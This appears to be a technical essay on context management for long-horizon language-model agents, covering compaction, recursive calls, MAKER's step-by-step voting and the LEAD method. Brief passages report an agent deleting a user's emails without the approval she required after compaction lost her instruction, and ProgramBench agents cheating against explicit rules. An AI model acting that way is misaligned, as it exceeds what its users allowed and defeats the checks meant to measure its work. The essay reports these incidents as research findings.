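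Sub-agents are separate model calls with their own contexts. The main model writes an instruction, a sub-agent carries it out, and only the answer returns to the main context. A sub-agent could read fifty web pages and return one paragraph. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalizes a version in which every call can make further calls, much like functions in a program. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the contexts as a stack and has the running model read only the top one. A sub-agent has only the information in its instruction, so sub-agents working in parallel may make incompatible decisions. *Key Challenges in Context Management*, an online guide, cites a warning about this from Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

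Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's prompt out of the context. Their harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its beginning and a way to access it. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece. It sees only the beginning of the code's printed output, while full results stay in variables. To classify 5,000 questions, it can write a short loop that makes 5,000 calls, whereas an agent that has to write out each request could delegate only a few. The final answer is also a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write at once.

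### What a checkpoint has to contain

All these methods have the model continue from a shorter record of the past, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint must contain everything the later steps need, or at least indicate where to find what is missing. If two histories lead to the same checkpoint but call for different actions later, the checkpoint is missing information the model needs.

Some tasks meet this condition easily. After 1,000 turns of the running-total task, the sum lies between −99,000 and 99,000, so a sign and five digits are enough to record it. Other tasks depend on instructions that are easy to overlook.

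In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that it deleted her inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. The same procedure had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. She also said she might have missed something else in the agent's settings.

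*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure in an experiment. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed at first. The summary then omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. A history without the condition could have produced the same summary, so the agent could not know to wait.

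Salle and colleagues found similar losses on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. The prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the model had instructions from the harness to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

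In 44 real programming sessions, compaction lost 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep the information required to continue a task and drop information that only affects whether they continue it correctly. An agent can also recover many of the requirements for what to build from its own files, but those files rarely show what the user told it not to do. The user's messages are usually much shorter than the agent's own work, so a harness could prevent much of this loss by copying them word for word into each new context.

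Checkpoints can also preserve mistakes, and a fresh context doesn't help if the checkpoint repeats the error. *Key Challenges in Context Management* describes a Gemini agent playing Pokémon that wrote a false belief about the game into its list of goals. The agent read the list at every decision and spent dozens of turns on impossible objectives. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, describes a similar error, in which Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, who wants tea only in the 2004 remake and lemonade in the original game.

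### A simple model of resets

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the benefits and risks of resets balance. Suppose the error rate at the *i*-th step since the last reset is *e*<sub>0</sub> + *ai*, rising steadily as in the formula by Guo and colleagues. Suppose also that each reset loses something vital with probability *q*, and that all errors are fatal.

If the harness resets the context every *L* steps, the growing part of the error rate averages about *aL*/2 per step, and the resets add *q*/*L* per step. The total is

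*e*<sub>0</sub> + *aL*/2 + *q*/*L*.

Longer intervals increase the middle term and shorter ones increase the last. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*L* = √(2*q*/*a*), with a remaining error rate of *e*<sub>0</sub> + √(2*aq*).

With *e*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001, *a* = 0.00001 and *q* = 0.02, the best interval is about 63 steps.

| Context | Average error rate over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
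|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 0.60% | 0.2% | 285 steps |
| Reset every 63 steps | 0.16% | 20% | about 430 steps |
| Perfect context at every step | 0.10% | 37% | 693 steps |

Resets make success on a 1,000-step task about 80 times as likely, but even with a perfect context the model would still fail 63% of the time. Context management can remove at most the second term of the remaining error rate, because *e*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at which the model makes errors regardless of context.

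Better summaries have a limited effect because the second term grows with the square root of *q*. Cutting *q* to a quarter only halves that term and raises success from 20% to about 27%. Short tasks do better without resets, because one reset midway through *n* steps avoids about *an*²/4 expected errors, which exceeds *q* only if *n* is greater than about 89. If *q* were zero, the best policy would be to reset after every step, which means making one call per step.

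Real resets differ from the model in at least two ways. An agent that can reread its files may recover from an omission, so the loss delays the task but doesn't make it fail. *q* may also rise with the interval between resets, because the agent has to read the whole history to summarise it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) says that a language model compressing 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the full history and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

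### How much compaction loses in practice

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss from a single compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts. The researchers stopped one successful run of each task partway through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the compressed version and completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of them.

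The result depended on where the agent's progress was stored. Its findings from web searches existed only in the context, while its changes in programming tasks were already in the files. In another condition, agents continued the programming tasks with the changed files but no summary.

| Share of the run completed before compaction | Search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, files only |
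|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Later compactions did more harm than earlier ones in searches, where there was more to lose, and less harm in programming. Early in the programming tasks, the summary didn't help. Among the failures, agents whose summaries omitted something critical were more likely to repeat finished work until they ran out of actions. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common when the agent gave up or finished too early.

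If each compaction loses 43%, *q* is 0.43, and even the best schedule of resets in the example above would give only about a 2% chance of completing 1,000 steps. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the test allowed the agent only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so any detour could cause a failure. The programming histories also averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens and didn't need compaction, so the test measured the loss from summarizing without measuring any benefit of a shorter context.

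Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses on longer and more realistic tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 went through at least 15 compactions per run at the lower limit. Both models have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers. Its score fell from about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more to 0.38 at 160,000.

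They also compared five methods in the same harness. None clearly beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work.

| Method (PaperBench score) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model summarises its own work | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Remove earlier reasoning before summarising | 0.43 | no loss |
| Smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Also save the full history to a file | no clear change | about 0.24 |

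Pruning old tool output, the fifth method, made little difference to either model, and none of the changes clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when the full history was saved, although saving it should have made compaction safer. The comparison covers only three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little. Salle and colleagues conclude that compaction does unusually little harm on such benchmarks, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk.

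### Gains from better context management

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee et al., 2025) found that web-search agents often fail because they fill their contexts with long, noisy pages. Its system, SLIM, has separate tools for finding and opening pages, and it periodically summarises the work so far. The ICML 2026 version reports that SLIM with OpenAI's o3 scored 56% on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It beat the best open-source alternatives by 8 and 6 percentage points respectively, with four to six times fewer tool calls. SLIM differs from those alternatives in more than its summaries, so the gains can't be credited to summarising alone.

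Zhang and colleagues tested several methods with GPT-5 on three tasks that require using different amounts of the input text. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires a few documents out of a thousand. OOLONG requires nearly every line of a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires nearly every pair of lines.

| Method, with GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
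|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the context | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 0.1 with compaction and just as low with the full text, which easily fitted in its window. Lost details therefore can't be the main reason for the low score, although Salle and colleagues cite it as an example of compaction handling a task badly. The score improved with loops that had other calls examine each piece and that stored the results exactly. Compaction may also look worse than it should on the other tasks, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

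The largest reported gain comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules players have to work out. Scores compare the number of actions a system takes with the number human players take. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. These are the best results for each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort.

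| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the difference in more detail. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing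 deletion with compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

Both comparisons changed the two settings together, so they can't show how much each contributed. Astra gained 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to "none". It presumably had little reasoning to preserve at that setting, which suggests that keeping more of the conversation also mattered. ARC Prize bases its scores on single runs, but a gap of more than 35 points at every effort level is unlikely to be due to chance.

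Most of Astra's losses with the Standard harness were context-management problems, in the sense that a better context removed them. The remedy was mostly to give the model more of its past, whereas in the running-total task models did better after a harness removed old turns.

### Whether choosing what to keep is part of the model's skill

ARC Prize treats the choice of notes as part of the test and says a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Astra's notes were already precise, with one recording a position as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Astra's Standard scores mostly rose with reasoning effort, while its Provider Adapter scores hardly changed, perhaps because extra thinking made up for the reasoning it had lost.

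How well compaction works depends on both the harness and the model that writes the summary. The harness determines when to compact and what to ask for, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls compaction a property of the agent's design. Its example is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which uses the same mechanism whatever model it runs. But when *CompAct-Bench* held the timing and the request fixed, the success rate still ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the summary.

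Writing a checkpoint is therefore a step in the chain, with error rate *q*. If a model mistakenly leaves a vital rule out of a summary, the next call fails because its context lacks that rule. The failure is both a context-management problem and a limit of the current model.

Models can get better at managing context with training, as they can at other steps. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model by reinforcement learning on tasks that include self-summarisation. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so part of the Provider Adapter gain may come from practice with that way of managing context. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger recursive model. Its results on their four tasks improved by a median of 28%, although the training tasks were unrelated.

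Dividing up a problem also takes skill. On chains of interdependent problems, the recursive harness raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers gave it hints on how to split the problems, its overall score rose to 65.6% and its mathematics score to 32.0%.

Even the best possible summary would lose some details that matter later, because the model can't always predict which ones will. Keeping the full history on disk preserves those details, but the agent will look for one only if something in its current context prompts it to.

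## One step per model call, with a vote on each step

If a checkpoint lost no information, it would be best to start a fresh context after every step. The Tower of Hanoi allows this because the disk positions and the previous move determine the next one. MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues, starts a fresh context for every move, and it completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

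MAKER ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got about one move in a thousand wrong even with a minimal context. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero, so fresh contexts alone would not have been enough. MAKER therefore generates each move several times and takes a vote.

### The algorithm

Each call contains the position, the previous move, the rules and the researchers' strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model then returns its move and the resulting position in a fixed format.

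The harness repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The next call receives only the winning move and the new position from earlier calls, not the model's reasoning.

The harness excludes from the vote any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the format, and queries the model again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. The format check also rejects positions in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice.

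Software that reads a model's output often tries to repair bad formatting instead, and the researchers did so in their first tests. They found that badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model treated a covered disk as free to move and so found three legal moves when there was only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

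### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that it loses, and multiplies the probability by ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The right answer therefore wins with probability

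1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The chance of getting through *s* steps is this number to the power *s*. With *p* = 0.99, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are as follows.

| Required lead *k* | Chance that a vote fails | Chance of no failure in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

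Raising *k* by one makes a failed vote 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. For a target probability *t* of completing the whole task, the required lead is

*k* = ln(*t*<sup>−1/*s*</sup> − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

rounded up. It grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

With *p* = 0.999, close to the measured accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce the chance of a wrong step to about one in a billion. The 50% horizon would rise from 693 steps to about 690 million without any change to the model. This calculation assumes errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

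The average number of valid answers per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), so the total number of calls grows as *s* ln(*s*). For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, a million-step task takes about 4.3 million calls. The calls for one step can run at the same time, but the steps must run in order. At five seconds per step, the 20-disk puzzle would take two months.

Putting *m* steps into each call multiplies the cost by 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>, because two answers now count as the same only if they match on all *m* steps. This growth is exponential but starts slowly. At 99% per-step accuracy, ten steps per call raise the cost by only 9%, a hundred raise it 2.7-fold, and a thousand raise it about 23,000-fold. At 99.9% accuracy, a thousand steps per call raise it only 2.7-fold.

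The cost formula therefore doesn't show that one step per call is best for an accurate model. Groups of ten steps would need almost no extra votes, and the harness would send the instructions a tenth as often. But the formula assumes that accuracy per step is the same in long answers as in short ones, which is doubtful because models often get worse as their own output grows. This decline is a better argument for single steps than the formula's exponential term.

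### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random samples of steps. The rates stayed about the same as disks were added, although each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. A step late in a long solution was therefore no harder than one in a short solution, provided the context was equally short. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more expensive reasoning models. The researchers estimated that the open model gpt-oss-20B would be cheapest, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable.

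They used *k* = 3, which the formula gives for a 95% chance of success at error rates between about 0.02% and 0.36%. After the first three rounds of sampling, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

A few steps took much longer than the others, and step 10,241 needed 18 rounds. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move left was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 there. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at the bottom of that peg and others at the top. These counted as different answers, so the votes for the wrong move were split, which probably helped the right answer win. Meyerson and colleagues saw no apparent reason why such steps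 should be harder than the rest.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts is much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines made of simple switches that each fail with probability *ε*. His basic method was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result, using another switch that can also fail. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, the majority result is wrong with probability

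*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

If *ε* is less than one sixth, repeating this process holds the error at a stable level, only slightly above *ε* when *ε* is small. If *ε* is one sixth or more, the error drifts to one half, and the output is no more informative than a coin toss.

Tripling the machine at every stage was impractical, because a calculation with 160 consecutive operations would need about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> parts. Von Neumann's second design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. If more than 93% of the wires in a bundle carried a signal, the bundle meant "yes", and if fewer than 7% did, it meant "no". Extra switches after each operation pushed the bundle back towards the nearer extreme. With switches that failed 0.5% of the time, he estimated the chance of a malfunction at about 3% for bundles of 1,000 wires and about two in ten billion for bundles of 10,000. The required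 bundle size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of operations, as *k* does in MAKER.

But MAKER needed far less redundancy than von Neumann's machines. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. MAKER needed a lead of three votes on each step for a million steps. The main reason is that ordinary software counts MAKER's votes and practically never miscounts. In von Neumann's machines, the parts that took the vote were as unreliable as the parts that did the work.

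*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains Evans and Schulman's calculation of how much information each faulty part of a circuit destroys. For parts with three inputs, their bound implies that a circuit made entirely of unreliable parts can't reliably compute a function of many inputs if each part fails more than about 21% of the time. MAKER avoids this limit only because a conventional computer counts the votes and keeps the state.

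Von Neumann's switches had only two possible outputs, while a model has many. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), he left open whether reliable computation was possible with more than two values. Having more possible outputs generally helps MAKER's voting, because wrong answers are less likely to match.

Von Neumann also saw that errors may not be independent. He called it "unrealistic" to assume that a part fails with the same probability whatever its inputs and history. He warned that a machine whose output feeds back into its input may repeat its own mistakes, much as language models do in self-conditioning. His remedy was to shuffle the wires in each bundle. MAKER's fresh contexts have a similar purpose, but they can't help when a short prompt misleads the model every time.

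### Steps with a favoured wrong answer

Voting makes the most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. The table shows the chance that the right answer wins against a single wrong one.

| Chance that one call is right | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% |

Correlated errors are errors that recur when the same step is sampled again. Suppose the model is much more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on one step in 100,000. About ten of the million steps will then fail, and a larger *k* makes this more certain. For a system to have an even chance of finishing, such steps would have to be rarer than one in 1.5 million. They are hard to detect from the average error rate, because ten bad steps in a million add at most 0.001 percentage points to it.

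Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But if the model consistently got one step in 100,000 wrong, a sample of this size would miss all such steps 90% of the time. The full run is better evidence because it covered every step and the right answer won the vote each time.

The full run also showed that the errors were not independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the harness accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Red-flagging reduced that number considerably, although it barely changed the average error rate. This suggests that red-flagging is useful mainly because it removes errors that voting can't.

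### Checkers Jumping and the LEAD method

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle in which some steps do have a favoured wrong answer. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start on opposite sides of a single empty cell and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so *n* = 17 needs only 323. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, and in one condition each move had its own model call and was decided by a vote that an answer had to win by three.

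OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at any step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero at most steps but above 50% at a few once *n* reached 12. GPT-5.2 also had steps with error rates above 50% at *n* = 15. Voting could not correct the errors at these steps.

Separate calls also make these errors permanent, because each call starts from the position it receives without checking it. In the two-state model of error and recovery, voting reduces *e* but *r* is zero. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

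Their method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when a step looks difficult. It first asks for the next move *n* times in separate calls and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. LEAD discards any attempt from the earlier position that doesn't reproduce the move already made. Each remaining attempt counts as one vote for the move in question, and LEAD repeats the process until one move leads by three votes.

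| Model | *n* | Moves | Solved with single steps and voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With simple voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle at *n* = 16 but never at *n* = 15, even though *n* = 15 takes fewer moves. A few difficult positions can explain the failures at 15, but length can't. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, switching from simple voting to LEAD raised the success rate from 0% to 60% at *n* = 16 but lowered it from 100% to 84% at *n* = 14.

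Some history can help. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 found the right next step from its hardest position half the time when it started at that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and worked forward, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The shortest context that contains all the necessary information is therefore not always the best one. This looks like self-conditioning in reverse, since correct earlier steps seem to have made a later one more reliable.

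Combining votes from different starting positions was the most important part of the method. Without it, o4-mini's success rate at *n* = 13 fell from 76% to zero. The rate fell to 28% without the extra moves ahead, and to 52% without the check against the previous move.

LEAD uses many more tokens than simple voting. For the 195 moves at *n* = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD and 1.5 million with simple voting. At *n* = 17, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million and 2.1 million. At that size, all 17 initial answers were sometimes the same wrong move, a version of the problem LEAD was meant to solve. Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of initial answers to 70 to make this less likely.

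The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MAKER, because it included the voting but not the red-flagging. The most common error on the difficult steps was dropping a checker from a long row of identical ones or adding an extra one. A format check like MAKER's, which rejects positions with a missing or duplicated disk, would catch these errors before the vote. The harness would need more calls, but the right answer might then win the vote. Pushkin and Abbé are unsure how much red-flagging would help with systematic errors. They also suggest that numbering the checkers could prevent many of the mistakes. If so, the difficulty comes partly from how the prompt describes the board.

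Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so combining them is promising. Suppose three models contribute equally to each vote, and each favours a wrong answer on one step in 100,000, independently of the others. On about 31 steps in the million, one model would then favour a wrong answer, but the right answer would still get about two thirds of the votes. With a required lead of ten, the chance that at least one of these 31 steps fails is about 3%. A million-step task would probably contain no steps where two models favour a wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues also propose rewording the prompt between votes, since a step may be difficult only under one particular wording.

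### Voting on less uniform tasks

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of MAKER, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next goal. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, criticise MAKER for assuming that the boundaries between steps are known in advance and for relying on brute-force sampling. They report that a system that learns where to sample could need 40% to 70% fewer samples, but they call this result preliminary. Their test, like MAKER's, was the Tower of Hanoi, so it gives little evidence about tasks with less regular steps.

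In a first test beyond Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues applied the method to multiplication. Here the model itself proposes how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine their results. Other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part up to a fixed depth. A similar vote selects the answer to each small problem and each combined result. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini correctly multiplied all the tested pairs of five-digit numbers and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers.

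An ordinary calculator does this instantly, so the method is the interesting part. Exact matching works for counting votes on disk moves, but two correct plans or programs rarely have the same wording, so they would be counted as different answers. The multiplication system solves this by using model calls to judge the candidates. These calls can also make mistakes, possibly the same ones as the calls they judge, so the system loses some of the advantage that MAKER had over von Neumann's machines.

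## Whether checkpoints written by people amount to programming

For the Tower of Hanoi, unlike the multiplication test, Meyerson and colleagues chose the steps, the contents of each call and the strategy before the run began. The million-step result is therefore open to an objection that comes naturally to programmers:

1. Language models complete long chains of dependent steps only if something cuts the chain at checkpoints.
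2. Somebody has to decide where to cut, what each checkpoint passes on, and how to check it.
3. If people make these decisions, they have specified an algorithm. The model merely carries out its instructions, like an interpreter, which is software that runs a program line by line.
4. A language model is a slow, costly and unreliable interpreter.

On this view, a model's success with checkpoints written by people shows that people can program the model, but not that it can carry out a long task on its own.

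Even if the argument is sound, it only removes a piece of evidence and gives no reason to think that models can't do long tasks without such help. It matters in practice because if people have to work out the steps of every task in advance, models can do only the long tasks that somebody has time to write out, which is already true of ordinary software.

The argument is weakest where it treats checkpoints as an algorithm. An algorithm specifies what happens at every step. An editor who asks for a town's history one chapter at a time, and has a colleague check each chapter, has decided how to divide and check the work but very little of what the chapters will say. Whether people have programmed a model therefore depends on how many decisions their instructions leave open. Length is a poor guide, because a two-line loop can produce a million steps.

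### MAKER as a short loop

MAKER leaves no decisions open. Its procedure is a short loop around a model call. A programmer could replace that call with a few lines of ordinary code that apply the same strategy, and the loop would solve the puzzle in about a second without any votes. By comparison, three model votes on each move would have used about 800 million tokens even if every answer had been only 256 tokens long, the shortest that Meyerson and colleagues print.

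The researchers also benefited from having an algorithm that determines the right answer at every step. This let them measure the model's error rate on a random sample of moves and work out how many votes they needed. They acknowledge that this may be harder for other problems.

They anticipate the objection that a program could solve the puzzle, and reply that they weren't interested in the solution. They distinguish insight, which means coming up with plans, from execution, and they supplied the strategy to study execution alone. For the same reason, they assume that someone has already defined the steps. They describe how a system could find a good division for itself as a separate open question.

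This is a fair reply. In Apple's experiments, models failed even when the prompt included the method, so having the algorithm wasn't enough. MAKER succeeded because of fresh contexts and voting, which aren't specific to the Tower of Hanoi. People can write that part of the harness once and use it for many tasks. The programming argument applies only to the strategy and the format of the position, which somebody has to write again for each new task.

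Meyerson and colleagues add that when the prompt contains no strategy, models most often suggest this one. So the model could probably have supplied the strategy too, but the million-step run didn't test this.

Edsger Dijkstra made a related complaint long before language models, in a note called *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He thought that instructing machines in ordinary language would make programming harder, because formal notation rules out a lot of nonsense that ordinary language allows. MAKER's prompt contains a possible example. It represents each peg as a list of disks but doesn't specify which end of the list is the top. A programmer would have had to specify this in the code, but the model has to infer it from a sample position. In the wrong answers at step 10,241, the slowest of the run, the model read the third peg from the wrong end but the first peg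 correctly, so the missing rule may not be the whole explanation.

### Procedures and judgement

Hospitals and tax offices also divide work into steps and check the results, and a nurse who follows a checklist is still considered competent. Meyerson and colleagues begin their case for MAKER with similar examples of large undertakings that depend on people carrying out detailed plans exactly.

The comparison shows that relying on a procedure isn't a sign of incompetence. However, people also wrote the hospital's procedures, and the hospital expects its staff to notice when a procedure doesn't fit the patient. MAKER's calls can't do this, because each one receives a single position and must return a single move. The comparison would be more convincing if someone gave people and models the same instructions for the same long task and the models needed no more checks than the people.

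A stronger reply is that many steps written in plain language have no equivalent in code. "Decide whether this customer is asking for a refund" is a clear instruction, but nobody could write rules that cover every way of asking. A program that calls a model for such steps is still a program, but the model is not replacing an ordinary interpreter, which could not run them.

Programmers could test this reply by replacing the model calls in a working system with ordinary code, one kind of step at a time. A larger drop in accuracy would mean the model had contributed more, and in MAKER accuracy wouldn't drop at all.

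The reply has a drawback, because a harness can't count votes on such steps by exact matching. The evidence that voting can carry a chain through a million steps therefore comes from a kind of step that doesn't require a model.

### Plans and tests in LongCLI-Bench

Models can also write the checkpoints or the program themselves, and they write checkpoints whenever a harness has them summarise their own work. When a model writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, error accumulation largely disappears, because the model must get only a few lines right and an ordinary computer carries out the million steps. This works for any task whose steps code can perform. For other tasks, the reply needs evidence that models succeed about as often with their own plans as with plans written by people.

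*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on 20 programming tasks. The tasks averaged 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and an expert needed over 1,000 minutes for each. An attempt passed only if the new functions worked and every existing function covered by the tests still worked.

| Help the agent received | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
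|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results between attempts | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan written by people | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Advice from people on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and advice | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The plans named the main stages but contained no detailed code. Agents could ask people for advice up to three times per task. These people described the next steps but refused to write code.

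A supplied plan raised the pass rate by 27 points for Codex and 42 for Claude Code, so in early 2026 the agents' own plans were a poor substitute on these tasks. But Feng and colleagues started with 958 university assignments and 50 workflows based on research and office work, and discarded those that Codex already handled well or that were hard to judge. The pass rates therefore don't show how often agents need a plan in ordinary work.

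The plans also did not amount to programs. A reliable interpreter with a complete program would succeed every time, but the agents with both a plan and advice still failed in 38% to 50% of attempts. The people had left many decisions to the agents, which got some of them wrong.

In *LongCLI-Bench*, agents with test results but no plan came within 1.7 and 3.3 points of their pass rates with a plan, a difference of one or two attempts if each figure is based on 60 attempts. These results don't support the abstract's claim that self-correction "offers marginal gains" and that human help does much more. Having more tries doesn't explain the gain from seeing test results, because when the same agents made three separate attempts without them, at least one attempt passed on only 20% and 25% of the tasks.

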